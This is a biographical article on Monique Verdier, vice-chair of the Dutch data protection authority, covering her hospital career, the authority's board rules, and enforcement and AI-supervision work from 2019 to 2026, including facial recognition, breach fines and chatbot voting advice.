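# Monique Verdier, vice-chair of the Dutch data protection authority

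## Hospital career and appointment to the data protection authority

Monique Verdier, a Dutch former hospital executive, joined the board of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, as vice-chair on 1 January 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026) still listed her as vice-chair in May 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether she held the position in December 2026. A new chair was due to start on 1 August, and the AP's chair picks the vice-chair, so her title could have changed that summer even if she stayed on the board.

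### The authority and its powers

The AP is an independent public body that checks how companies and government bodies handle personal data. Most of its powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since May 2018. The GDPR gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see it or have it erased, and requires organisations to have a legal ground for using it. A Dutch implementing act establishes the AP and sets out how the government appoints its board. Since 2023 the AP has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI.

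Much of the AP's work starts with complaints and breach reports. Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain, and the AP must look into the complaint to an appropriate degree. Organisations must also report certain data breaches. In 2024 the AP received 7,119 complaints and 37,839 breach reports, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), which Verdier signed with the chair, Aleid Wolfsen, and the third board member, Katja Mur. The AP can also open investigations on its own initiative, but the three conceded in their preface that it had carried out too few.

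In a large investigation, AP staff establish the facts, assess them against the law and write a report of findings, which usually forms the basis for a sanction. The AP can issue a reprimand if the breach is small or a fine would be too great a burden on the offender. It can also order an organisation to stop a practice by a deadline or face a penalty payment. Or it can impose a fine, which for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The turnover rule makes very large fines possible. In 2024 the AP fined Uber €290 million for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States, its highest fine up to May 2026, as DutchNews.nl reported.

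Even so, formal sanctions are rare. *Jaarverslag 2024* counts six fines, four orders and seven reprimands for the year, against 2,213 mediation talks, compliance talks and letters explaining the rules. In one case handled informally, parents complained that a municipal health service might have breached medical confidentiality by advising their son's school without their knowledge. The health service had already conceded the point, but the parents did not know what it had done to prevent a repeat. When the case returned to the AP on the parents' objection, AP staff telephoned the health service and checked the measures. The service then wrote down its new procedure and sent it to the parents, who withdrew their objection.

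Anyone who disagrees with an AP decision can lodge an objection, which a different department of the AP examines, and can then go to court, where the AP can be overruled. In October 2024 the district court in The Hague reduced a €50,000 fine that the AP had imposed on the police to €30,000. The police had used camera cars in Rotterdam during the pandemic without first assessing the privacy risks. That same month the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the AP's strict reading of "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data. In a case against the Dutch tennis association, the AP had held that a purely commercial interest could never qualify. The court ruled that a lawful commercial interest can qualify, and left it to the Amsterdam district court to decide whether the association met the remaining conditions.

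The government must ask the AP for advice on any bill or regulation that involves processing personal data. In 2024 these ranged from cameras in slaughterhouses to the registration of taxi rides. The AP objected to 12 proposals as submitted, had serious comments on 29 and had no comments on 22. It cannot block a bill, but its opinions usually lead to changes in the draft and sometimes influence the parliamentary debate.

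### How the board works

A chair and two other members lead the AP. All three are appointed by royal decree, which in practice means the government decides. The implementing act lets the chair serve a second term of five years, as the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2021) explained when the cabinet agreed to reappoint Wolfsen, who had led the AP since August 2016.

Under the board rules of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the chair appoints one of the two members as vice-chair by written decision, without a minister's involvement. The rules set no term for the position. A vice-chair can therefore lose the title but stay on the board.

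The vice-chair replaces the chair when the chair is absent or the post is vacant. During that time, all the rules for the chair also apply to the vice-chair. The board meets in private, in principle once a week, to decide on proposals prepared by the AP's directors. The members aim for unanimity. If they fail to reach it, they postpone the matter for a week, unless it cannot wait, and then decide by majority.

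Two provisions complicate the majority rule. Each member can hold a portfolio, meaning responsibility for one of the AP's themes, and the board cannot take a decision on that theme without the member's consent. If only two members are present at a meeting and they disagree, the chair's vote decides. A vice-chair standing in for the chair would have that casting vote.

A member who disagrees with a decision can have a note explaining why entered in the minutes, but the meetings are closed, so outsiders seldom learn who argued for what. Fines and formal opinions from these years are therefore decisions of the AP, in which Verdier was one of three members, unless a record shows she had a larger role. The most likely evidence of a larger role is the members' division of portfolios, which the AP must publish on its website.

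The rules also cover conflicts of interest. A member who fears that a case could call their impartiality into question can ask the chair to be excused from it, and the chair can ask the vice-chair. The board can also excuse a member who has not asked, even if the only concern is an appearance of bias. An excused member takes no part in discussing or deciding the case.

### Hospitals, coaching and teaching

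Verdier worked in health care before joining the authority's board. The fullest outline of her earlier career is a short biography in ECP's *Nationale Privacy Conferentie 2022* (2022), the speaker notes for a Dutch privacy conference. It describes her as a former executive, adviser and "toezichthouder" (supervisor) in health care who spent years on the executive boards of the Groene Hart hospital in Gouda and the Albert Schweitzer hospital in Dordrecht.

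The executive board of a Dutch hospital runs the institution and answers to a separate supervisory board. As an executive board member, Verdier therefore shared final responsibility for the whole organisation. The biography gives no dates for either hospital and does not indicate how the executives divided the work, so it is unclear whether she oversaw a particular field, such as patient records or information technology.

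The Dutch word "toezichthouder" can mean a regulator, and people routinely use it for the AP itself, but it can also mean a member of a supervisory board. The second sense fits much better here, because the word appears beside "executive" and "adviser" in a list of roles within health care, and the biography mentions no post at a regulator or a ministry before 2019. It is unclear which supervisory boards she sat on.

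According to the same biography, Verdier also worked as an executive coach and moderator while she was an executive, and taught leadership and personal development in hospitals. ECP described this work in the present tense in January 2022, three years after she joined the AP, so she may have kept some of it up. Her AP post would have left time for it, since *Jaarverslag 2024* lists the post at 0.83 of a full-time job in both 2023 and 2024, the same as Wolfsen's, while Mur worked full time. Board members may hold outside positions, but the board rules require the AP to publish them and forbid any that could harm its work.

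Verdier signed the annual report as "ir. M.J. Verdier". "Ir." is the Dutch title for someone with a university degree in engineering or a related technical or agricultural subject. These documents contain nothing else about her education, including her subject or university. Wolfsen, by contrast, signed as "mr.", the title of a law graduate. Verdier brought experience of running large organisations that hold sensitive data and have to comply with the rules the AP enforces, but neither her degree nor her career suggests that she specialised in privacy law.

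Health care, her former sector, accounted for 11% of the objections lodged against AP decisions in 2024. That year the AP also reviewed proposed billing rules for medical care and a bill for a national eHealth contact point. No document links Verdier personally to any of these files. The board decides collectively, so her background alone is not evidence that she led on them.

### Appointment

The AP had a difficult year before Verdier joined. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* published a critical article about the state of the authority. Days later, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, summarised press reports that staff were leaving, that the AP lacked authority, and that its working environment and career prospects were poor. The member also raised questions about the chair, whom the reports portrayed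 as rigid, self-willed and inclined to push decisions through.

Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, answered that the article had put a damper on a festive day. He told the Tweede Kamer that he had since spoken with Wolfsen and took a somewhat less gloomy view. Neither the press allegations nor the minister's reply establishes how bad things were inside the AP.

In the debate, Parliament also asked whether the minister or the chair, Wolfsen, was in charge of appointing the board's third member. If the complaint was that the chair forced decisions through, it mattered whether he could also choose the colleagues who were supposed to restrain him. Formally he could not, since a decree in the Staatsblad (2019), the official gazette for Dutch legislation, confirms that members are appointed and reappointed by royal decree. This does not establish how much informal say Wolfsen had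 before a name reached the cabinet.

Under the 2016 board rules of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the board consisted of a chair and "at most" two other members, so a board with an empty seat still met the rules. The 2025 rules prescribe a chair and two members, without the words "at most".

Verdier took office on 1 January 2019, about seven months after the debate. The government's reasons for choosing her remain unclear, and nobody in the parliamentary exchange mentioned her or described the kind of person the government was looking for. The appointment may have been a response to the criticism, given its timing and her background as an experienced manager and leadership coach, since the authority was reportedly losing staff.

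Wolfsen presumably chose Verdier as vice-chair, since the 2016 rules left that choice to the chair, as the 2025 rules still do. He already knew the AP well from serving on its advisory council before he became chair, while Verdier had spent her career elsewhere.

The third board member was Katja Mur, who is listed with Verdier and Wolfsen in the agenda of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for 2020 to 2023. It is uncertain when Mur started and whether she or Verdier filled the seat that parliament had asked about. The same three people still made up the board in March 2025, when they signed the annual report for 2024.

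Verdier's long stay implies at least one reappointment, although its date is unclear. If her term was five years, like the chair's, it ended on 31 December 2023. *Jaarverslag 2024* lists her as vice-chair throughout 2024, so the government would have renewed her mandate around the start of that year. A second five-year term would run until 31 December 2028, but that date would change if ordinary members serve a different term from the chair.

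## Privacy enforcement and public statements, 2019 to 2022

### The agenda for 2020 to 2023

Verdier, Wolfsen and Mur signed the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' four-year agenda, *Focus AP 2020-2023*, which set three priorities: trade in personal data, digital government, and AI and algorithms. Data trade covered both brokers who build and sell profiles and ordinary companies that resell the data they collect. The board gave the example of a company that sells step-counter results without permission to an insurer, which uses them to set someone's premium. On digital government, the board wanted public bodies to secure their files better and be more reluctant to link them, because people usually have no choice about giving the state their data.

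The AP had no separate responsibility for AI at the time. The board based its authority on the GDPR, which covers any algorithm that uses personal data and has specific provisions on profiling and automated decisions. The AP therefore had no authority over algorithms that used no personal data.

The board worried that organisations fed algorithms wrong or unlawfully obtained data, and that neither the people affected nor the AP could always see how a decision was made. It also warned that a system can learn prejudice from factually correct data, or treat a correlation as a cause. People should be able to get an explanation of the process, its main elements and how these led to the outcome, and organisations had to meet the GDPR's requirements on human intervention.

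The agenda had four themes each for data trade and digital government, including smart devices and election campaigns. It had only one for AI, which was to design a system of supervision with other organisations.

The AP followed up in February 2020 with a paper on how it would supervise algorithms. Its most prominent case on algorithms concerned the Dutch tax authority, which had used the nationality of childcare benefit applicants as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. The AP published its findings in July 2020 and called the practice unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of applicants' nationality, according to the AP's *Jaarverslag 2021*.

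Beyond such cases, progress was slow. The AP admitted in its 2020 annual report (*Jaarverslag 2020*) that supervision of algorithms that process personal data was failing to get started.

### Facial recognition in supermarkets

Verdier's best-documented subject in these years was facial recognition. In June 2020 the AP wrote to the supermarkets' trade association to explain the rules. Identity Week's *Netherlands warns supermarkets on facial recognition rules* quoted her as saying that a supermarket could find out at the push of a button how often someone came in and what they bought. She feared this would lead to constant monitoring in every shop and on the street, which she called a "surveillance society".

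Six months later the AP issued a formal warning to a supermarket in Alphen aan den Rijn, a branch of the Jumbo chain, according to Computable. Cameras at the entrance had scanned the face of everyone who came in and compared it with a database of people banned from stores. The system deleted faces that didn't match after a few seconds. The AP asked the owner for information on 6 December 2019, after media reports, and he switched the system off two days later. But he told the AP that he wanted to turn it back on to protect customers and staff and prevent shoplifting.

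The warning carried no fine. In it, the AP told the owner that using the system again would violate the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data, such as facial measurements, to identify people. The AP considered two of the ban's exceptions, explicit consent and a need for authentication or security that serves a substantial public interest.

Verdier rejected both the consent and security arguments in the AP's press release, which the European Federation of Data Protection Officers (EFDPO) republished as *Dutch DPA issues Formal Warning to a Supermarket* (2021). The owner said he had warned customers about the cameras, but she replied that walking into a shop does not count as consent. On security, she said that the law's only example is a nuclear power plant, and that preventing shoplifting is nowhere near as important as preventing a nuclear disaster.

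She also argued more broadly that facial recognition "makes us all walking bar codes". A system could link a scanned face to a name, for instance through a social media profile, and then decide whether that person was a suspect or a customer worth profiling. If cameras with facial recognition were everywhere, everyone could be followed all the time.

A reader commenting on Computable's article objected that this ignored the shopkeeper's actual problem. The reader argued that the shopkeeper only wanted to keep out a small group of people who had misbehaved before, and that nobody would stop him from posting a guard who remembered their faces. Any further use could be judged when somebody proposed it. This is a fair reply to the bar-code argument, which relies on uses the owner had not planned. It does not answer the legal argument, because the system had to scan every customer without their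 consent to find the few with a ban. The AP repeated in a later guide that supermarkets may not use the technology in this way, according to Biometric Update's *No facial recognition in supermarkets, says Dutch data watchdog*.

Verdier spoke publicly for the AP on facial recognition, but she did not necessarily lead the case. *Jaarverslag 2020* quotes her on the subject, Mur on bank data and Wolfsen on phone location data, which suggests that the three divided up the public statements.

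### Booking.com

In December 2020 the AP completed an investigation of Booking.com, which it fined €475,000 for reporting a data breach too late. This was the AP's first international investigation as lead authority, the regulator that handles a cross-border case on behalf of its European counterparts. The AP led the case because Booking.com has its headquarters in the Netherlands.

The breach began in December 2018, when criminals phoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and talked them into revealing their login details for a Booking.com system. The criminals obtained the names, contact details and bookings of 4,109 people. They also obtained credit card data for 283 of them, including the security code in 97 cases.

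Article 33 of the GDPR requires organisations to report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. By the AP's account, Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days after the deadline. According to a commentary by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2021), the company argued that it first had to investigate whether a breach had occurred, that it finished doing so on 4 February, and that its report three days later was therefore on time.

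The dispute is about what it means to be "aware" of a breach. If the reporting period starts only when an internal investigation ends, a company can extend its own deadline by investigating slowly. Booking.com had weakened its case by writing in its report to the AP that it had become aware of the incident on 10 January. It did not contest the fine, so no court ruled on the question.

Verdier explained why reporting a breach late is a serious violation in itself. Even without card details, she said in the press release carried by EFDPO, a fraudster who knows when someone booked and which room can pose convincingly as the hotel and ask for payment. She accepted that a breach can happen to any company, even one with good precautions. But after a timely report the AP can order the company to warn its customers at once, so that criminals do not have weeks to defraud them. Booking.com first told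 its customers on 4 February, 22 days after the date on which, in the AP's view, it knew about the breach.

The AP later monitored Booking.com more intensively. According to Privacy Web's *Booking.com meldt datalekken op tijd na ingrijpen AP*, the company was now reporting breaches on time, although criminals were still taking over hotel accounts to defraud guests.

### Patient records at two hospitals

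The AP fined two hospitals in these years for failing to protect patient records from their own staff. The first was the HagaZiekenhuis in The Hague, which reported in April 2018 that employees had opened the record of a well-known Dutch person without authorisation. The hospital's internal inquiry found that 197 employees had opened the record, 100 of them unlawfully. The hospital later corrected the number of unlawful cases to 85.

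In June 2019, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined the hospital €460,000 under Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires appropriate security (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2019). The hospital did not require two-factor authentication, in which staff prove their identity in two ways, and did not check often enough who had opened which records. The AP also ordered the hospital to fix both problems by 2 October 2019 or pay €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000.

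Verdier was already on the board when the AP fined the hospital, but the investigation had started before she joined. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Dutch hospital fined for GDPR violations over patient file access* (2019) quoted Wolfsen speaking for the AP about the fine. Nothing connects Verdier to the case beyond her seat on the board.

Verdier did speak on the second case, in which the AP fined OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, €440,000 under the same article in February 2021. Between 2018 and 2020, OLVG had not properly checked who opened which records, and its systems had security shortcomings. A student who worked part-time scheduling appointments had found that she could open the files of friends and celebrities, some of them going back 15 years. She told the management, which did not deal with the problem, according to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam hospital fined €440,000 for breaches of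 patient privacy* (2021). The AP began its investigation after a tip from a worried citizen and media reports.

According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the AP first raised the standard fine to €390,000 because the records contained very sensitive data about thousands of patients and the poor security had lasted a long time. It then added €50,000 because OLVG had broken its own internal policy. This made the hospital more culpable, since it evidently knew what it should have been doing.

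Verdier told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that people should be able to trust that what they tell their doctor stays confidential, and that it was unthinkable that outsiders could browse through a doctor's notes. As a former hospital executive she knew the setting well, but she was not the only AP official to speak on the subject. Wolfsen had said much the same about the HagaZiekenhuis. OLVG made the required improvements and did not appeal.

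### TikTok

In 2021 the AP fined TikTok €750,000 for giving its Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement only in English. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, dates the decision to 9 April and lists the rule as Article 12 of the GDPR, which requires clear information. The AP reasoned that children who could not read the statement could not know what TikTok did with their data.

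The AP had begun a wider investigation in May 2020, when TikTok had no main establishment in the EU and any national authority could act against it. During the investigation, TikTok established itself in Ireland, which gave the Irish regulator responsibility for the case. The AP could still rule on the privacy statement because that violation had already ended, but it handed over its other findings. Verdier said it was now up to Ireland to finish the investigation and issue a final ruling, as quoted in NL Times' *Netherlands hits TikTok with €750,000 fine for child privacy violations* (2021).

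TikTok contested the fine. It told Euronews (2021) that a Dutch privacy statement had been available since July 2020 and that the AP had agreed to this as a way to resolve the issue. The translation is a weak defence, because the fine covered the period before it appeared. An agreement with the AP would matter more, but only TikTok's account of it is known.

Besides the language of the privacy statement, Verdier discussed child safety, which the fine itself did not address. She said making and watching videos on TikTok was great fun, but warned that people with bad intentions also used the app. In Child in the City's *Dutch data protection authority fines TikTok over privacy failure*, she welcomed the greater control TikTok had meanwhile given parents over their children's accounts, but still urged parents to talk regularly with their children about their videos and how other users responded.

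### Shortage of staff and money

The board said the AP was far too small for its work. The minister for legal protection and the AP had asked the consulting firm KPMG to study the matter, and in 2020 KPMG concluded that the AP needed to grow from 184 to 470 full-time posts to carry out its legal tasks. Its budget would have to rise from €25 million to €66.3 million by 2025. For comparison, the Dutch competition and consumer authority had 641 posts.

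In their foreword to *Jaarverslag 2020*, Verdier and her colleagues wrote that the AP could hardly investigate serious data breaches and that people with a complaint had to wait half a year. About 1,500 complaints were waiting, and companies seeking approval for their internal rules on sending data outside the EU had to wait five years. The AP's fines from these years are a poor guide to how many organisations broke the law, because it lacked the capacity to impose enough fines and chose the cases in which it expected to have the most impact.

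Besides the funding problem, KPMG found that the AP's internal operations and IT were still at a very early stage of development, and that it lacked basic functions such as risk analysis and a way to measure its own effect.

The minister raised the 2021 budget slightly, to match what the AP had spent in 2020, and left any further increase to parliament and the next cabinet. In February 2021, parliament passed a motion supporting a larger budget. That October the AP asked for €100 million a year, well above KPMG's figure, arguing that other Dutch regulators had similar budgets.

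The new coalition agreement offered, in total, less than a third of the €41 million increase that KPMG had recommended. The AP's budget would rise by up to €8 million over several years, with almost €4 million more for algorithm supervision. The AP was to work out this supervision from 2023, the year it set up its Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA). The board called the general increase a step in the right direction but said far more was needed.

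### Parliament and the privacy conference

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) asked for €100 million in *Digitalisering, tegenmacht en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens* (2021), a paper for a parliamentary round table on digitalisation. It told members of parliament that it had sufficient legal powers but lacked the money to use them properly. It also argued that no regulator could supervise algorithms alone, because the same system can raise questions of privacy, consumer protection, competition and discrimination. Before using an algorithm, the AP said, organisations should ask whether they need one, whether it suits the purpose and what data it relies on. The paper does not name a speaker, so it is unclear whether Verdier represented the AP at the session.

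Verdier was on the programme of the National Privacy Conference in January 2022. ECP's speaker notes list her alongside the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, Microsoft's Dutch security officer Martin Vliem and the philosopher Haroon Sheikh, who led research on AI and public values for a Dutch government advisory council. The notes do not give the subject of her talk, and there is no known record of what she argued.

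## Supervision of algorithms and AI, 2023 to 2026

### The coordinating task

The Dutch government gave the AP a coordinating task on algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Politico reported that Prime Minister Mark Rutte's new cabinet had pledged to create an algorithm regulator within the AP. Alexandra van Huffelen, the digital minister, who had previously been in charge of the tax authority, told Politico that the regulator would oversee how organisations build algorithms and what happens once they use them. A member of parliament who had helped uncover the scandal doubted that the state had done nearly enough to prevent another one.

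The government adopted the decision on 22 December 2022, and the AP announced a new directorate on 16 January 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Order on Data Protection Authority's supervisory role over AI algorithms*. The directorate became the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA). The law firm Pinsent Masons explained that the AP received extra money for the work but had to rely on its existing powers. The government left open whether it would expand those powers later.

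The DCA tracks the risks of algorithms and AI across the country and reports on them twice a year. It also brings Dutch supervisors together and gives guidance on current and forthcoming rules, according to EUI's *Gerald Hopster*, a profile of one of the department's founders. In a 2025 position paper, *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) listed discrimination, arbitrary treatment and lack of transparency as particular concerns.

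Coordination matters because several regulators can have authority over the same algorithm. The Dutch government gives two examples besides the AP in a letter. The competition and consumer authority can step in when a company uses an algorithm to mislead consumers, and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) oversees algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and safe. The AP can use its GDPR powers, which predate the DCA, when an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency.

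In a Tweede Kamer debate, one member called the new body a supervisor that does not supervise, complaining that it would mostly hold meetings. The member wanted inspectors to go into organisations and demand to see and check their systems. This is a fair description of the DCA, but not of the whole AP. *Supervision of algorithms and AI*, an AP presentation (Kulk, 2023), shows the department alongside the AP's ordinary GDPR supervision, which the AP was also strengthening for algorithms that use personal data.

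A lack of capacity was the more serious problem. Verdier, Wolfsen and Mur announced in their foreword to the 2022 annual report of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published in 2023, that 2023 would be a year of algorithm supervision, but added that the AP still needed far more money and staff. Two years later, they conceded that the AP had too little capacity for guidance and supervision on algorithms and AI.

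### Verdier's part in the work

It is unclear whether algorithms and AI are Verdier's portfolio. The 2025 board rules of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens do not assign portfolios to individual members.

The board members' public actions are mixed evidence on whether Verdier held the AI portfolio. The AP quoted her in its 2025 warnings about chatbots and about AI training by Meta and LinkedIn. But Mur signed an August 2025 letter about a central subject of algorithm supervision, automated risk selection, in which software picks out people or cases for closer checks (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). If Verdier did hold the AI portfolio, either it excluded this subject or Mur could still handle it.

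The DCA has its own director, Sven Stevenson, who represented the AP at a responsible AI event in January 2024. Stevenson (2024) argued in *Oog voor algoritmevervorming* that responsibility goes beyond complying with the law. It is unclear which talks or panels Verdier has taken part in since 2023, so her press statements are the best guide to her views.

### Meaningful human intervention

In spring 2025 Verdier commented on an AP survey of 1,600 companies. Many were not sure whether they used algorithms to process personal data, and those that used them were often unsure what kind. Companies that bought software from others had especially little control over it. According to *Dutch DPA Calls for Stronger Business Oversight of Algorithms and AI Use*, a summary by the privacy consultancy Aphaia, Verdier said that businesses needed knowledge and practical support to make lawful and ethical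 decisions. She added that they were asking for more knowledge and that the AP would work with them to provide it.

This is the closest she is known to have come to commenting on human intervention in automated decisions. The AP was consulting companies on this at the time, and its draft guidance explains its position in detail.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, organisations may make decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan, only if an exception applies. The restriction does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part, so organisations have an incentive to have an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Under European guidelines, such token involvement is not enough. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published in March 2025,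 explains how to distinguish meaningful involvement from token involvement.

The reviewer first needs to know the subject and roughly how the algorithm reaches its results. Someone who understands only the subject would have to redo the assessment to judge the output. When one person cannot master both, as in some medical decisions, the AP suggests using a team.

The reviewer must also be able to consider facts that the algorithm does not take into account. An algorithm might flag an unusually high amount as possible fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It might mark a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, although a colleague could see that the worker had been at the dentist.

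The AP sets no minimum time per decision, because the suitable amount varies, but it warns against daily quotas and targets. As an example of what can go wrong, it cites a large social network where badly paid moderators had a few seconds to judge each post that an algorithm had flagged.

Authority means that the reviewer may overrule the algorithm and can do so in practice. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. An employer can also undermine a reviewer's authority by punishing mistakes harshly, because agreeing with the algorithm is then safer than overruling it.

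A badly designed system can mislead even a competent reviewer with enough time and authority. People tend to trust computer output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. A risk score in red suggests guilt, and a label such as "potential fraudster" affects how the reviewer interprets everything they read afterwards. Sorting cases alphabetically by place could lead to more investigations of people in Amsterdam than of people in Zoetermeer. The AP proposes that reviewers sometimes decide a case before they see the algorithm's answer, and that organisations mix random cases in with the ones the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspicious.

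The AP does not assume that people decide better than algorithms. Reviewers have prejudices too, and some distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. The AP also cautions in the draft that perfecting the human review can distract from the bigger problem that the decision itself may be unethical.

In its response to the consultation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, argued for a stricter rule, under which an algorithm may support a decision but must never be decisive. Under the AP's draft, a thorough human analysis before a decision becomes final can count as meaningful even when an algorithm has in effect made the decision. CAIDP's rule would be harder to evade, but it would also exclude systems in which people carefully check a finished recommendation. CAIDP also wanted a duty to shut down a system once people can no longer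 control it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published its final guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* on 24 July 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the guidance offers examples and questions to help organisations set up their own review.

In April 2026 the AP published draft guidelines on what an organisation must explain to people who face a fully automated decision, and when and in what form it must do so (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026).

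### The tax service

The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, is the clearest example of how hard these requirements are to meet. In its August 2025 letter on risk selection, the AP asked for a plan under which being selected as a risk would have significant consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention, and the service would check for discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals. In its reply, the Belastingdienst acknowledged that the AP had raised three serious concerns: that the service might be unable to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, that it did not check regularly for discrimination, and that human intervention was sometimes missing or could not be demonstrated.

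On 11 November 2026 the news agency ANP reported that the tax service fell short on ten of the twelve points the AP had checked (Dagblad010, *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond*, 2026). The AP found that the tax service still could not demonstrate that human intervention was meaningful and did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. The service also gave too many employees access to some systems and did not sufficiently record who looked at which data.

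The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, and without records of how reviewers work, neither the AP nor a taxpayer can tell a real check from a token one. The finding on human intervention concerns this lack of proof. It does not establish that tax officials simply approved whatever the software selected.

The AP said the tax service was improving, but slowly, and called for more investment. The tax service was not satisfied with the results either and was looking for improvements it could speed up. Its spokesperson said it would still take several years to get data protection in order everywhere.

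To find out whether a selection rule affects one ethnic group more severely than others, the tax service needs some information about ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to use. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP told the finance ministry in September 2026 that the tax service may, in exceptional cases, use such data to check for discrimination.

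### AI training by Meta and LinkedIn

Verdier's next known statement on AI concerned Meta's plan to train its AI on the public posts, photos and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users unless they objected before 27 May 2025. That April the AP urged users who did not want this to act. In the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Take action now if you don't want Meta AI training* (2025), Verdier warned that "you lose control over your personal data" and that data people had once posted on Instagram or Facebook would soon be in an AI model.

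The AP also said it was "questionable" whether the plan's opt-out met the legal requirements, according to Euronews. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the lead regulator, so the AP could only consult with it and advise Dutch users to protect themselves.

In September 2025, the AP also urged LinkedIn users to block the use of their data for AI training. From 3 November, LinkedIn planned to train AI on names, photos, work experience, public posts and other profile data, and it had switched the setting on by default, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog urges LinkedIn users to block AI data use* (2025). Private messages were excluded. The data went back to 2003, and the AP objected that people could not have known at the time that LinkedIn might use it this way, according to bz.nl's *AI trainings on LinkedIn* (2025).

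Verdier argued that personal data cannot be removed from a model once a company has trained it on that data, and that nobody can predict how the model will later use the data, according to Digital Watch's *LinkedIn default AI data sharing faces Dutch privacy watchdog scrutiny*. The first claim is slightly too strong, since a company could retrain the model without the data, but retraining is expensive and a company is unlikely to do it for one person. Her advice to object before training is therefore sound, because objecting afterwards is much less effective.

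The Irish regulator obtained some changes from LinkedIn, which had told it about the plan in March 2025. After a review, LinkedIn made its notices to users clearer, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*. LinkedIn also agreed to limit the amount and kind of data it would use, according to Pinsent Masons' *LinkedIn changes gen-AI training plans after data watchdog intervenes*. Nothing suggests that Verdier's warning led to these changes.

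In October 2026 the EU member states backed an amendment to the GDPR that would treat AI training on personal data as a legitimate interest, so companies would not need consent. The campaigner Max Schrems called it a gift to American tech companies, according to Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026). The member states must still negotiate the amendment with the European Parliament. If it passes, the law will move against Verdier's position, and the AP will find it much harder to argue that plans like Meta's lack a legal ground.

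### Chatbots as voting aids

On 22 October 2025, a week before the Dutch general election, the AP warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to vote for. It had compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two Dutch websites that match a user's opinions with the parties' positions. The results are in the AP's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies* (2025).

In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. The chatbots put D66, the VVD, the SP and the PvdD first much less often, and the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never.

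The chatbots almost never recommended some of the smaller parties, even when the opinions the AP entered matched those parties' positions exactly. A working voting aid should get that case right, so this is better evidence than the 56% figure, which is weak evidence by itself because it depends on which opinions the AP entered. Dutch News (2025) reported that the AP blamed the training data, which nobody can verify and which includes wrong and outdated information from the internet.

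Verdier said chatbots seem like clever helpers but consistently fail as voting aids. Voters might unknowingly receive advice to vote for a party that does not suit them best. In the Dutch statement carried by Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*, she said this directly affected the integrity of free and fair elections.

The test supports her first claim well. Her claim about elections also depends on how many people ask a chatbot for voting advice and follow it, which the test did not measure. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) went further, stating that AI "gets it completely wrong". That conclusion is too broad for a test of four chatbots, and newer models may give different results.

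### Risk reports and the AI Act

The DCA, a department of the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), published its first risk report, *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, in July 2023. It covered everything from single, simple algorithms to complex machine learning. The second report, published in 2024, was titled *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*. Later reports also covered the AI Act, and the AP called the lack of progress in implementing it worrying. The main delays were in designating supervisors, funding their work and preparing the standards that organisations needed in order to comply. According to the AP, these delays were one reason the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act by 12 to 18 months.

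The AP and the RDI had already jointly advised the Dutch government on supervision of the Act in November 2024. They recommended that existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors where possible, that the AP cover much of the rest, and that the AP and the RDI coordinate.

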